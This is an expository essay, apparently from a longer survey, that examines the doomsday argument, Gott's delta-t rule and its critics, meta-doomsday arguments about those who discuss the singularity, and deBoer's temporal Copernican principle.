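This is the Welsh share of the combined population. If she began by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally probable, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Now suppose she uses a larger class that contains everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The denominator changes, but the new fraction is the product of two shares:

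Welsh share of the whole class = UK share of the whole class × Welsh share of the UK

Her birth in Wales is evidence that both shares are large. If her beliefs about the two shares are independent, she can estimate each one separately, so she reaches the same conclusion about the Welsh share of the UK whether or not the class includes North Americans.

The second example applies this to the doomsday argument. Let N(S) be the total number of *Homo sapiens* and N(H) the total for the whole genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and other extinct relatives. Let f be the *Homo sapiens* share, so that N(S) = f × N(H). If Alice's class is her own species, the likelihood is 1/N(S). If it is the genus, the likelihood is 1/N(H), which equals f/N(S). Brewer and colleagues say that the extra f doesn't matter if she wants to know N(H), but acknowledge that it does if she wants to know N(S) or f.

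People who worry about the end of humanity want to know N(S), the total number of humans who will ever live. If f, the human fraction of the reference class, doesn't depend on N(S), it drops out of the calculation. For example, if humans are a tenth of the class in both histories, the class is ten times the human total in each, and the probability of 200 billion humans is still 91 per cent. But this requires the rest of the class to grow in proportion to the number of humans, which wouldn't happen if the rest were Neanderthals, because their number is fixed even if humans colonise the galaxy.

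Holding the number of other members fixed is more realistic, and it makes the answer depend on the size of the class. With the same prior of 1 per cent for 200 billion humans and 99 per cent for 200 trillion, including 20 trillion other beings in either case lowers the posterior for 200 billion from 91 per cent to about 10. Including 200 trillion others lowers it to 2 per cent. Far more animals than that have lived, so if the class includes all animals, the doomsday argument has almost no effect. Brewer and colleagues say that dependence between the unknown quantities is normal when people apply FIC, and their appendix includes a correction for it. Their claim about reference classes therefore fails for the doomsday argument.

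The requirement that the class be large enough raises a further problem. Suppose there are two possible histories, each with 200 billion humans, but in one of them 200 trillion posthumans come later. If the class contains only humans, the probability of the short history, the one without posthumans, stays at 1 per cent. If the class also contains the posthumans, that probability rises to 91 per cent. Brewer and colleagues would include the posthumans, since the question is about them. They warn that too small a class turns FIC into FNC, which leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem. But this warning gives anyone who is content with FNC no reason to include the posthumans.

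Brewer and colleagues acknowledge other strange results. Someone born in Monaco who starts with a flat prior, as Alice did, would assign a probability of 3/4 to Monaco having more people than the United States. The last survivor of a global disaster could count backwards from the end of history, find that she is number one, and take this as evidence that few people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues reply, much as Bostrom did about the Cro-Magnon, that a sound method can mislead people in unusual positions. They add that the survivor would know plenty about past populations anyway. But the question at issue is whether our own position is unusual.

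### When a known chance should guide belief

In *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), Teruji Thomas approaches the problem through objective chance, the kind of probability a fair coin has of landing heads. Philosophers generally accept David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says you should usually match your confidence to the chances you know. Thomas asks what you need to know about yourself for this principle to apply.

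When you toss a coin in everyday life, you assign heads a probability of 1/2 already knowing who you are and roughly what time it is. You don't first imagine lacking this knowledge and then adjust the 1/2 for it. Thomas therefore applies the principle to people whose evidence picks out one person and time in each possible world. In his version of the doomsday case, the total number of people who will ever live is equally likely to be 100 billion or 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. Under SSA, learning this multiplies the odds of an early end by a million. Thomas says that you should be 50 per cent confident of an early end *after* you learn your rank, because only then do you know exactly where you are.

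It follows that before you learned your rank, you should have favoured the long future by a million to one. Thomas agrees that this sounds ridiculous. But someone who has no idea when in history they live is already in a ridiculous position, so he isn't very worried if the right beliefs for them are surprising.

He derives a rule called Proportionality from this principle. In many cases, your confidence that you are in a particular situation should equal the expected number of people in that situation divided by the expected number who share your evidence. In the two-room case, where heads creates one person and tails creates two, the expected number of people who wake after heads is 1/2, and the expected number who wake at all is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2. Before you see your room number, the probability of heads is therefore (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3, as it is under SIA.

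The reasons behind this 1/3 are different, though. SIA treats your existence as evidence for larger populations. Bartha and Hitchcock explain this with what they call a "just-so story", in which the people of each possible world are drawn at random from a stock of possible people, so a larger world is more likely to include you. Leslie complained that this treats us as disembodied souls hoping for a body. Thomas adds that even if the story were true, you might have been certain of your own existence before considering any evidence, in which case your existence couldn't be evidence for anything. His own argument needs neither a stock of possible people nor a reference class.

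I find Thomas's principle the most convincing way to resist the doomsday argument when the chances are known. It also deals with Adam's deer and the gamma-ray burst, since the known chance of each doesn't change. But we don't know the chance that humanity will end early. If you are unsure whether it is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, you can use the principle to work out how confident to be in an early end if either figure is right, but not whether living early in history is a reason to favour the 50 per cent. You also can't use it to choose between the presumptuous philosopher's theories, unless each had a known chance of being true.

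### Actual people and possible people

Olum reduces the dispute to two experiments. In both, you are in a large pool of volunteers, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. She fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. In the first experiment, she chooses all the volunteers at random. If you find yourself in a room, the probability of tails is about 99 per cent, and it drops to 50 per cent when you learn that your room is among the first ten. In the second, she has promised to include you either way. Finding yourself in a room then leaves the probability of heads at 50 per cent, and learning that your room is among the first ten raises it to about 99 per cent.

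Everyone accepts these answers but disagrees about which experiment is more like being born. Olum chooses the random one because everybody in it can reason in the same way. The experimenter can promise places to at most ten people, because the coin might land heads, so when it lands tails at least 990 of those in the rooms had no such promise. His comparison is imperfect because an unlucky volunteer is still in the waiting room and can notice that nobody chose her, while people who are never born can't notice anything. A defender of SSA can therefore say that each of us can take our own existence for granted without any special promise.

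Olum has another argument that doesn't depend on the waiting room. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates fewer. Under SIA, the probability of heads before you look at your room number falls steadily towards zero as the number of people heads creates falls to zero. Under SSA, it stays at 1/2 as long as heads creates at least one person, then drops to zero when heads creates nobody. The jump is awkward for SSA, though its defenders can say that a jump makes sense between one observer and none.

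The disagreement disappears if both groups exist, as in the example of the thousand planets, or if someone repeats the coin toss many times and creates people after every toss. Olum finds it strange that so much should depend on whether both groups exist. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes of a quantum coin toss are real, so whether the doomsday argument applied would depend on which interpretation was correct. Bostrom and Ćirković don't see this as a fault, and think it would be interesting if counting observers could help to test one interpretation against another.

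The rules conflict only when one history is real and the other is merely possible. In that case, SIA and FNC compare the *number* of people in your position in each history, while SSA and FIC compare the *fraction* of the reference class in your position. For example, exactly one person is the 100 billionth human born whether humanity ends at 200 billion people or at 200 trillion, but in the longer history that person is a thousand times smaller fraction of everyone who ever lives.

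## Estimating the time left from the time elapsed

The doomsday argument needs a prior for the total number of humans. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, proposed a method that seems to need no prior, only something's current age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) quotes Gott's account of how he thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott had no reason to think he had come at a special time in its history, so he gave himself a 50 per cent chance of having come during the middle half of its existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

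Gott (1993) published this reasoning in *Nature* as the delta-t argument. Astronomers have done well by assuming that we don't live in a special part of the universe, because few places are special. Gott makes the same assumption about time.

### From an age to a forecast

Call the thing's age t_past, the time it has left t_future, and the sum of the two T. If you observe it at a random moment in its life, the fraction that has already passed, t_past/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is a 95 per cent chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. If it is 1/40, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if it is 39/40, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. So, with 95 per cent confidence:

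t_past/39 < t_future < 39 × t_past

More generally, the future is at least Y times as long as the past whenever the fraction is no more than 1/(1 + Y), so:

P(t_future is at least Y × t_past) = 1/(1 + Y)

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. By Gott's rule, there is a 95 per cent chance that we will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, an even chance that we will last another 200,000, and a one in six chance that we will last another million. Leslie's doomsday argument can only make people more pessimistic. But as Monton and Kierland point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), anyone who thought humanity had almost no hope of lasting a million years should become more optimistic if they accept Gott's rule.

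### Counting years and counting births

Gott also applied the rule to births and got a much shorter forecast. He estimated that about 70 billion people had been born so far, so the rule predicts with 95 per cent confidence that between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion more will be born. Olum notes that even 2.7 trillion births would take only 19,000 years at the current birth rate.

| | Counting years | Counting births, at the current birth rate |
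|---|---|---|
| Humanity's past | 200,000 years | 70 billion births |
| 95 per cent range for its future | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | about 13 to 19,000 years |
| Even chance of lasting at least another | 200,000 years | about 500 years |

The forecasts differ because the population has grown so much. Suppose humanity lasts another 200,000 years at today's birth rate. If you count years, we are halfway through, which is an ordinary position. But about 28 trillion people would be born in the second half, compared with 70 billion in the first, so we are in the first 0.25% of births. The two methods would agree only if the birth rate had always been the same. Measuring history by economic progress would give yet another forecast.

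In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom prefers to measure time in births rather than years, using a "population clock" that advances by one unit whenever somebody is born. Few people were alive in most of the past 200,000 years, but a randomly chosen person probably lived when there were many. Gott's premise seems to require the population clock too. In his 1993 *Nature* paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, he assumes only that you are "a random intelligent observer", and such an observer is more likely to live in a year with many people than in one with few.

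Gott also applies his rule to births when he considers expansion into space. He reckons that if we colonised the galaxy, at least a billion times as many people would live in the future as have lived so far. With Y equal to a billion, his rule gives this a chance of about one in a billion.

### The prior inside the rule

In 1994 P. Buch objected in *Nature* that Gott had left out the prior. Gott replied that his rule follows from Bayes' rule if the prior for the total duration is proportional to 1/T. For someone who observes at a random moment, the calculation is then the same as the one for birth ranks with a 1/N prior, except that it measures time instead of births:

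P(T > Z given t_past) = t_past/Z

The chance that the Wall would last more than 32 years in total was 8/32, or one in four. This matches Gott's forecast at the Wall, which left a one in four chance that it would stand for more than another 24 years.

So the rule does have a prior, 1/T, although you don't get to choose it. The best argument for this prior came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who pointed out that it doesn't favour any scale of time. Monton and Kierland illustrate this with a park visitor who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. A stopwatch beside one geyser shows how many minutes it has been erupting. If she has misread the display and the unit is years, she should keep the numbers in her forecast and change only the unit, as the 1/T prior implies.

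Olum thinks a prior that gives the same weight to every tenfold range of durations is unreasonable for any ordinary thing. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the probabilities can't add up to one unless you impose limits. Gott suggested an upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years. That leaves about five million tenfold ranges, of which only five lie between one year and 100,000 years. Someone who used this prior when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961 would have given it about a one in a million chance of having a duration in that span. Monton and Kierland answer that a sensible person would set a much lower limit, since nothing on Earth is likely to outlast the Sun, and could still give equal weight to every tenfold range well below that limit.

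Benétreau-Dupin shows that without the assumption that we live at a typical time, we would still get a forecast, just a different one. If you were sure that you were in the first tenth of something's life, for instance, you would predict that its future will be at least nine times as long as its past. He thinks the mistake is using one precise prior to represent complete ignorance, because we shouldn't be able to learn something from nothing.

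### Long-lived things are easier to find

Caves argues that the Bayesian version is also wrong, because it ignores a selection effect. Suppose that half of all geysers erupt for one hour and the other half for ten hours, and that they start at random times. If you arrive at a random moment, you will find about ten times as many ten-hour geysers erupting as one-hour geysers. You then learn that yours has been erupting for 30 minutes. Any given minute is a sixtieth of a one-hour eruption but only a six-hundredth of a ten-hour one, so this age is ten times as probable for a one-hour geyser. The two factors cancel, and the chance that yours is a ten-hour geyser is 1/2, the same as if you had watched it start.

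From a thing's age, you can generally infer only that its total duration is at least that long. The rest of your forecast should come from your prior, meaning what you already knew about things of its kind. Gott's rule is correct if you know that something is in progress but not how old it is, since you are then equally likely to be at any point in its life. But you need the age to turn this into a date, and once you know the age, you have to use the prior.

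Caves gives examples where the prior is obvious. Applied at a woman's 50th birthday party, Gott's rule would give her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and sees that 20 have passed, has exactly 10 minutes left, but Gott's rule would give him a two-in-three chance of having at least that long.

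The rule also fails if you are observing something because of the stage it has reached. Gott warns against using it at a friend's wedding, because you came to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland describe a tour bus that takes you to watch a geyser start erupting and leaves after a few minutes. You would have seen those minutes however long the eruption was going to last, so you can't infer its length from them. The rule wouldn't help even if you came across a newly married couple by chance, because you already know roughly how long marriages last.

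### Dogs, world leaders and Broadway

In December 1999 Caves made a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would die before then, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Under his own rule, Gott's expected gain was $3,000. He refused, saying "I don't do bets", and objected that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) reports that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

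Gott's objection is correct, but accepting it means giving up most of what made the rule interesting. In a list compiled without regard to age, about half the dogs will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give an old dog an even chance of doubling its age. Gott's predictions about the Wall and *Homo sapiens* were each about one thing whose age he knew.

The same problem affects Gott's own test. In *Space Longevity*, he reports on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper came out. The 95 per cent range was correct for 94.55 per cent of them, with one case undecided and assuming that nobody would still be in office after the age of 100. This result is less impressive than it looks because he chose the leaders by date, not by how long they had been in power. A survey of all the dogs in a city would probably give a similar result.

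The ranges are also so wide that a single success is weak evidence for the method. In 1996 Gott predicted with 95 per cent confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. His rule had given them only a 10 per cent chance of winning by then, compared with 26 per cent if every team had an equal chance each year.

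Caves thinks the real weakness of Gott's rule is its long forecasts. He compares Gott's forecast for *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, with two simple alternatives. In one, a journal has the same chance of closing each year and lasts 60 years on average. In the other, its chance of closing falls with age, but more slowly than Gott's rule implies.

| Chance that *Nature* lasts more than | Gott's rule | Constant risk | Slowly falling risk |
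|---|---|---|---|
| another 123 years | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| another 492 years | 20% | 0.03% | 3% |
| another 1,107 years | 10% | about one in 100 million | 0.2% |

Caves argues that a forecast should take into account that a journal depends on people whose careers last a few decades. He doesn't claim that either alternative is accurate.

Yet the rule sometimes works for things of known age, and Olum used Broadway shows to find out why. He collected the running times of shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. Under Gott's prior, equal numbers would have closed in each tenfold range of days. Instead, closures peaked at around 50 to 100 days and then fell sharply. Beyond the peak, the distribution of running times was close to 1/T^1.7, excluding a few very long runs.

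Caves had shown that Gott's forecasts for things of known age are correct if the prior is proportional to 1/T², and the exponent of 1.7 is close to 2. Gott's prior gave too much weight to long runs, and ignoring the selection effect gave them too little, so the two mistakes nearly cancelled out. On Olum's curve, a show past the peak has about a 62 per cent chance of doubling its run, compared with 50 per cent under Gott's rule. The rule does worse for new shows. It gives a show that has run for four days a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within another 156 days, but the true figure was 78 per cent.

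### When age is still a guide

Monton and Kierland accept that Gott applies his rule too widely, but they defend the idea behind it, that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will often continue. You would be much more surprised to see a geyser stop while you watched if it had been erupting for years than if it had been erupting for a few minutes. A marriage that has lasted decades will probably outlast one that began a few weeks ago, even though Gott's numbers are wrong for both. After infancy, however, older people have less time left than younger people.

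One reply to Caves is that the 1/T prior might describe only things in progress now, in which case it already includes the selection effect. Caves can accept the mathematics, because a prior of 1/T for things in progress is equivalent to a prior of 1/T² for all things of that kind. He also agrees that Gott's rule is the best available when you can't identify any relevant timescale, but he thinks such cases are rare, especially among things that people make or run.

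They also reply that the selection effect may be absent or more complicated, because things may not start at random times. Bostrom describes a case where you could only have made your observation while the thing was in progress, and the effect disappears completely. A human who wonders how long humanity will last is in this situation, though Monton and Kierland call it far-fetched. No human can live after the last human has died, whereas Gott could have visited Berlin after the Wall was gone. Supporters of SSA and SIA disagree about whether a long-lived humanity is more likely to contain you, so Caves's geyser example can't settle that question.

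Even without the selection effect, Gott's rule needs a scale-free prior, and we know too much about humanity to use one. Olum points out that many of the dangers we face come from recent technology, and how long humanity existed before inventing it has little to do with whether we will survive it. He also thinks that if we don't die out or lose our technology fairly soon, we will probably colonise the galaxy and last a very long time. A prior based on this view has one peak at an early end and another at an enormous future, unlike the smooth curve that Gott's rule assumes.

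## People who discuss the singularity as the group being sampled

The doomsday argument usually treats you as a random member of humanity. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin argues that this group is too large. Animals can't think about the doomsday argument and most humans never do, so anyone who does belongs to a much smaller group. He calls its members "DA-Doomers" and suggests you treat yourself as a random one of them.

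The group was about 25 years old when Turchin wrote in 2018, since he dates wide discussion of the argument from 1993, when Gott's paper appeared. By Gott's rule, the group had an even chance of disappearing within another 25 years, by 2043. Turchin notes that many forecasts of the singularity or the end of the world fall between 2030 and 2050.

Turchin gets other dates by counting articles or people. About 100 academic articles on the argument had appeared, and at the current rate another 100 would take about 30 years, so the median end is around 2049. If at least 10,000 people had thought about the argument, and newcomers kept arriving at a steady rate, the median end is 2036. Turchin also says, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than 1,000 articles will ever appear, which would take 270 years, but by Gott's rule 1,000 is the 90 per cent limit. The 95 per cent limit is 2,000 articles,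 which would take about 570 years.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern reached a similar date in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025). LW stands for LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI that opened in 2009. Gwern found 44 earlier mentions of the doomsday argument there in 16 years, or 2.75 a year. The median forecast is another 44 mentions, which at the same rate would take until 2041. The 95 per cent range is 1 to 1,716 more mentions, which corresponds to dates from late 2025 to 2649.

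Gwern is joking. He opens by saying that we can relax about AI, and he attributes the agreement with Turchin's date to "divine benevolence". He also warns readers that, because they are thinking about the doomsday argument, they may be Robo, a forum user who had claimed to think about it more than once a day. The arithmetic is correct, though, and one of the jokes contains a serious point. Gwern forbids anyone replying to him from estimating how long people will keep making *his* argument, because the first reply to a new idea doesn't come at a random time. Turchin similarly says that Carter, who invented the doomsday argument, couldn't treat himself as a random member of the group that discusses it.

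### Choosing a start date and a unit

There is an ordinary explanation for why 2041 and 2043 are so close. If you count years, the rule comes down to this:

median end = 2 × year of calculation − year the discussion began

Gwern did the calculation seven years after Turchin, which adds 14 years to the date, but used a starting year 16 years later than Turchin's, which subtracts 16. Any number of mentions other than 44 would also have given 2041, because Gwern converts the mentions back into years at their average rate.

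The same formula can be applied to discussion of the singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the idea in a 1993 essay, but the statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 about machines that design better machines. Counting from 1965 instead of 1993 moves the median end date, calculated in 2026, from 2059 to 2087.

| What you count | Year of calculation | Even chance of an end by | 95 per cent chance of an end by |
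|---|---|---|---|
| Years of doomsday discussion, from 1993 | 2018 | 2043 | 2493 |
| Years of LessWrong, from 2009 | 2025 | 2041 | 2329 |
| Years since Vinge's essay, 1993 | 2026 | 2059 | 2653 |
| Years since Good's paper, 1965 | 2026 | 2087 | 3185 |
| Years since Good's paper, 1965 | 1993 | 2021 | 2525 |
| People, if their number doubles every five years | 2026 | 2031 | 2048 |

(Gwern's later limit of 2649 is the top of a two-sided range, with a 2.5 per cent chance of going beyond it.)

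Someone who did the calculation in 1993, and dated the discussion from Good, would have got 2021 as the median date for its end. People still discuss the singularity, but this doesn't refute the rule, which gave only an even chance that the discussion would end by then. However, each year that passes moves the forecast two years later, whatever is happening in AI research. By 2026, the median date had passed for everyone who did the calculation from Good's date before the middle of 1995. The same will be true of everyone who does it in the first half of the discussion, however long the discussion lasts.

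Counting people brings the end much closer. Suppose the number of people who have ever joined the discussion doubles every five years. There is an even chance that the final total will be at most twice the present one, which the discussion would reach in five years. There is a 95 per cent chance that it will be at most 20 times the present one, which would take:

5 × log₂(20) ≈ 22 years

The starting date no longer matters, but the rate of growth does. With a doubling time of ten years, both periods would be twice as long.

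Someone who used this method in 1993 would have expected an end by 1998, and been 95 per cent sure of one by about 2015. A defender could reply that hardly anybody had joined the group by 1993. If it doubled every five years, it would have grown almost a hundredfold since then, so only about 1 per cent of its members would have made that mistake. If the discussion stopped today, half of all its members would have joined within the last five years.

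But this last fact holds whenever the discussion stops, even if it was unlikely to stop then. Suppose the discussion has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year. Anyone who joins has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it end within five years, not 50 per cent. If you knew the yearly chance, it would be odd to disregard it because many people had joined recently.

Turchin checked whether the group was growing exponentially and found that it wasn't. Google searches for the doomsday argument fell by more than half between 2008 and 2017, and views of its Wikipedia article roughly halved between 2015 and 2018. Scholars didn't lose interest, though. They published 14 articles on it in the six years to 1994, 24 in the six years to 2006 and 20 in the six years to 2018, while passing mentions rose from 30 to 160. The singularity may have attracted people faster, but exponential growth would have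 to slow down eventually even if nothing terrible happened. If 10,000 people discussed the singularity now, and the number doubled every five years, the group would include all eight billion people within a century.

### Everyone outside the group

Most people never discuss doomsday or the singularity, and under SSA their existence affects the probabilities. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, imagines a world of a thousand humans in which a coin toss adds ten more people if it lands heads or one more if it lands tails. The added people make up about 1 per cent of the population on heads and 0.1 per cent on tails, so discovering that you are one of them raises the odds of heads about tenfold. If you then learn that you were the first person added, the odds fall about tenfold, returning to roughly their original value.

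The people who discuss the singularity are in much the same position. Suppose that 200 billion humans will live whatever happens, and that either 20,000 or 20 million of them will ever join the discussion. You are among the first 10,000 to join. If you count yourself as a random human, then:

P(you are among the first 10,000 to join) = 10,000/N

where N is the number of humans who will ever live. N is 200 billion in both cases, so joining early isn't evidence about how many others will join. If the discussion might end because humanity dies out, N will be smaller in that case. But that is just the ordinary doomsday argument, and the narrow group adds nothing to it.

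Turchin's date of 2043 therefore depends on excluding everyone who never thinks about the subject. It is hard to see why people in the discussion should reason as though they could only have been part of it, since all of them were outside it until they first heard of it. This objection applies even if, as Turchin could say, only people who ask the question need an answer to it. Even Brewer and colleagues, who say that the choice of class makes no difference if the class is large enough for the question, would presumably consider this class too small for a question about humanity.

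There is also no obvious place to stop narrowing the class. Turchin describes an even smaller one, made up of people who believe that the right class is those who know about the doomsday argument. He thinks it may contain only a few people, including himself. He had the idea in 2007. By Gott's rule, a class that had just come into existence should have had very little time left, but the world was still there in 2018. Turchin replies that the moment of discovery is the one that counts as random. That is hard to reconcile with his reason for excusing Carter, which was that a discoverer's position isn't random.

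### What would come to an end

Even if 2059 were a sound forecast, it would only be about a discussion. Turchin accepts this and holds that the argument predicts the end of whatever class you choose. The class could end because humanity dies out, but also because people get bored or Wikipedia publishes a refutation clear enough that nobody worries about the argument again. Cyborgs or other descendants might replace us, or human minds might merge into one superintelligence, leaving very few observers without anybody having died.

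Gott's rule doesn't divide the probability among these endings, so you have to use other evidence to do that. If you think there is a one in twenty chance that the discussion will end because of extinction, an even chance that it ends by 2059 becomes a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction by then. Turchin doesn't think the narrow version predicts a catastrophe. To predict one, he adds a separate argument about why we see no other civilisations.

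The question of whether the singularity is coming will be settled once it has happened or has clearly failed to happen, so people will then have little reason to discuss it. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point about anthropic questions in general. It argues that people who wonder about their place in history, and have no better way to answer than anthropic reasoning, mostly live soon after the invention of science, because later people will know much more and will rarely need to ask.

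If that is right, people who ask are early both in a history that ends next century and in one that fills the galaxy. The likelihood of being early, *given that you are asking*, is close to 1 in both cases, so by Bayes' rule, being early doesn't change the odds between the two histories. This explains well why people who worry about an approaching singularity always find themselves before it. It is less convincing for people who worry about being early in general. As Turchin points out, if civilisation lasts for billions of years, people in its first few million years might still be surprised by their position.

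Turchin also suggests using several reference classes at once. Animals have existed for about 400 million years and civilisation for about 5,000, but people have discussed the doomsday argument for only a few decades. If each lasts about as long again, the people capable of thinking about doomsday will disappear first, along with most of the human population, while some humans and many animals survive. He takes this to predict a collapse of civilisation rather than the destruction of the Earth. But the order comes entirely from assuming that each will last about as long again, which always gives the newest thing the shortest future. The order would be the same if people stopped discussing doomsday because they had all agreed on the answer.

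### Machines in the reference class

If machines replace humans, the effect on the doomsday argument depends on whether the machines count as observers. Suppose you initially assign a 1 per cent probability to humanity dying out after 200 billion people, 9 per cent to 200 trillion machine minds following those 200 billion people, and 90 per cent to 200 trillion humans living with no machine minds. You then update on the fact that your birth rank is 100 billion.

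| History | Before | SSA, counting only humans | SSA, counting humans and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| Replacement by machines | 9% | 89% | 1% |
| A long human future | 90% | 1% | 8% |

If only humans count, the short human histories gain equally, and replacement ends up far more probable because it began more probable. If machines count too, replacement becomes a long history in which humans would be surprisingly early, so most of the probability goes to extinction. Under SIA, all three histories keep their original probabilities whether or not machines count.

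Anyone who uses SSA has to decide what a machine would need to count as an observer. Gott defines an intelligent species as one that is self-conscious and able to reason. A machine that could reason but wasn't self-conscious would fall outside his reference class, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine is self-conscious. Anyone using SSA would also have to decide what counts as one machine observer. A single AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, so counting models gives a very different total from counting copies.

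Turchin discusses an argument by Pereira (2017) that avoids drawing a sharp boundary around the group being sampled by weighting each observer by the size of its consciousness. This would explain why you are a human and not an animal, although animals are far more numerous. It would also make it surprising that you aren't a superintelligent machine, if such machines will exist and have much larger minds than ours. Pereira concludes that they probably won't exist. Turchin replies that you aren't an animal because animals can't think about anthropic questions. This explanation doesn't cover superintelligent machines, which presumably could think about such questions, so he suggests that they might work without having anything like a human's moments of experience, in which case nobody should expect to be one.

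An AI system could also apply the doomsday argument to itself. If it counted only AI systems, and their cumulative number doubled every year, it would find a 50 per cent chance that the last one would appear within a year and a 95 per cent chance that it would appear within a little over four years. If it counted the years since Good's paper, it would get 2087, as a human would. It would have no better reason than we do to choose one class over the other. Even if the short forecast were right, the system's class might end because people had replaced it with a different kind of AI.

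Turchin also uses the rule to forecast AI. In 2016 he dated AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gave a 50% chance that the research would either succeed or stop by 2076. He notes that this was close to the median forecast of 2062 in a survey of experts. By 2026, the same calculation gave 2096. Evidence that AI was arriving sooner would not have changed the result, because the calculation uses only the length of time people have been trying.

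### Applying the argument to itself

In 1997 P. T. Landsberg and J. N. Dewynne argued in *Nature* that Gott's reasoning undermines itself. If it can predict how long a species will last, it should also predict how long a theory will last before someone refutes it. Gott's theory is much younger than humanity, so by his reasoning it should be refuted before humanity goes extinct.

In 2026 the argument is 33 years old, so Gott's rule gives it a 33/533 chance, or about 6 per cent, of surviving another 500 years. Humanity is 200,000 years old, so the rule gives it about a 0.25 per cent chance of dying out in that time. Together these figures imply at least a 93 per cent chance that somebody will refute the argument before humanity dies out. Anyone who believes Gott's rule should apparently conclude that it is probably false. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, also call the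 argument self-refuting.

The objection works against anyone who applies Gott's rule to everything. But a valid argument can't be correctly refuted, however long people study it, so if you assume the rule is valid in order to make the calculation, you already have information about whether anyone will refute it. In the same way, the prisoner watching the timer already knows when the gas will be released. The objection therefore doesn't affect a version of the rule that applies only when you have no other information. By January 2005 Monton had accepted this version and added a note to the paper saying that he now thought Gott's argument was mostly right.

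People might also stop discussing the argument without refuting it, which would not show whether it was valid. The same rule applies to Landsberg and Dewynne's objection, which was published four years after Gott's paper and so should disappear slightly sooner. The objection does not affect Leslie's version of the doomsday argument, which contains no claim about how long things of every kind will last.

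Turchin mainly uses the term "meta-doomsday argument" for an estimate of how likely the doomsday argument is to be valid. He treats published opinion as a rough prediction market in which scholars stake their reputations. Eight authors support some version of the argument and 11 oppose it, which gives a probability of 8/19, or 42 per cent. He then weights the authors by h-index, a measure based on how often their work is cited, and gets 74 per cent. But he mistakenly divides the opponents' total score by 20 instead of 11, and the corrected figure is 62 per cent. His lists are also doubtful, since he counts Monton as an opponent despite the 2005 note, and Bostrom as a supporter while describing Bostrom's position as uncertain.

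Turchin uses the 74 per cent to derive a probability of about one half that humanity will die out in the next few centuries. He assigns two-thirds of the 74 per cent to versions of the argument that predict an early end, and then treats extinction as certain if those versions are valid. But even if Leslie's version is valid, it doesn't make extinction certain, because its result still depends on how probable you thought an early end was beforehand.

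## DeBoer and Alexander on how likely it is to live at a special time

In 2024 the essayist Fredrik deBoer used much the same assumption as Gott, that we don't live at a special time, to argue against expecting a great transformation. He was responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had been warning that AI would soon bring the most consequential revolution in history. DeBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle* is named after the principle in cosmology that humans have no privileged place in the universe. He asks people who write about AI to start by assuming "that we are not occupying a particularly important time period within human history".

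Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer allows them another 50,000, for a total of 300,000. Harari might live for 100 of those years, which is one part in 3,000, or 0.033 per cent, though deBoer gives it as 0.33 per cent. He concludes that Harari is not entitled to assume that the most important period falls within his own life. If humanity lasts a million years, the share drops to 0.01 per cent.

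DeBoer also argues that people tend to think they and their times are special because they experience everything through their own minds. He lists writers and executives who he thinks make this mistake, and suggests they need their times to matter because they want to matter themselves. He doesn't rule out that someone could live at a special time, but he says such a claim needs extraordinary evidence.

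A moment picked at random from human history has a one in 3,000 chance of falling within a particular hundred years. A century-long period would be about twice as likely to overlap with a hundred-year life. DeBoer also asks about the chance of overlapping with any particularly important period. If history contained 20 of them, each a century long, that chance would be about 1.3 per cent.

DeBoer's own account of history raises a bigger problem. He says that the inventions of roughly 1830 to 1970, such as electrification, modern sanitation and flight, changed human life immensely more than the iPhone. Those 140 years are about 0.05 per cent of his 300,000 years. If he is right about them, important changes are heavily concentrated in a short, very recent period, and a year picked at random is a poor guide to when they happen. For example, a Victorian who followed his principle would have dismissed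 the Industrial Revolution while living through it.

### Years, people and progress

DeBoer's list includes the blogger Scott Alexander, who replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. Alexander first checks the principle against the past. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, during deBoer's lifetime, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. If such dangers were spread evenly over 300,000 years, the odds against this would be thousands to one. Alexander's other example, that the biggest climate shock also came in deBoer's lifetime, is weaker, because he concedes in a footnote that the warming of 130,000 years ago was larger, although it took several thousand years.

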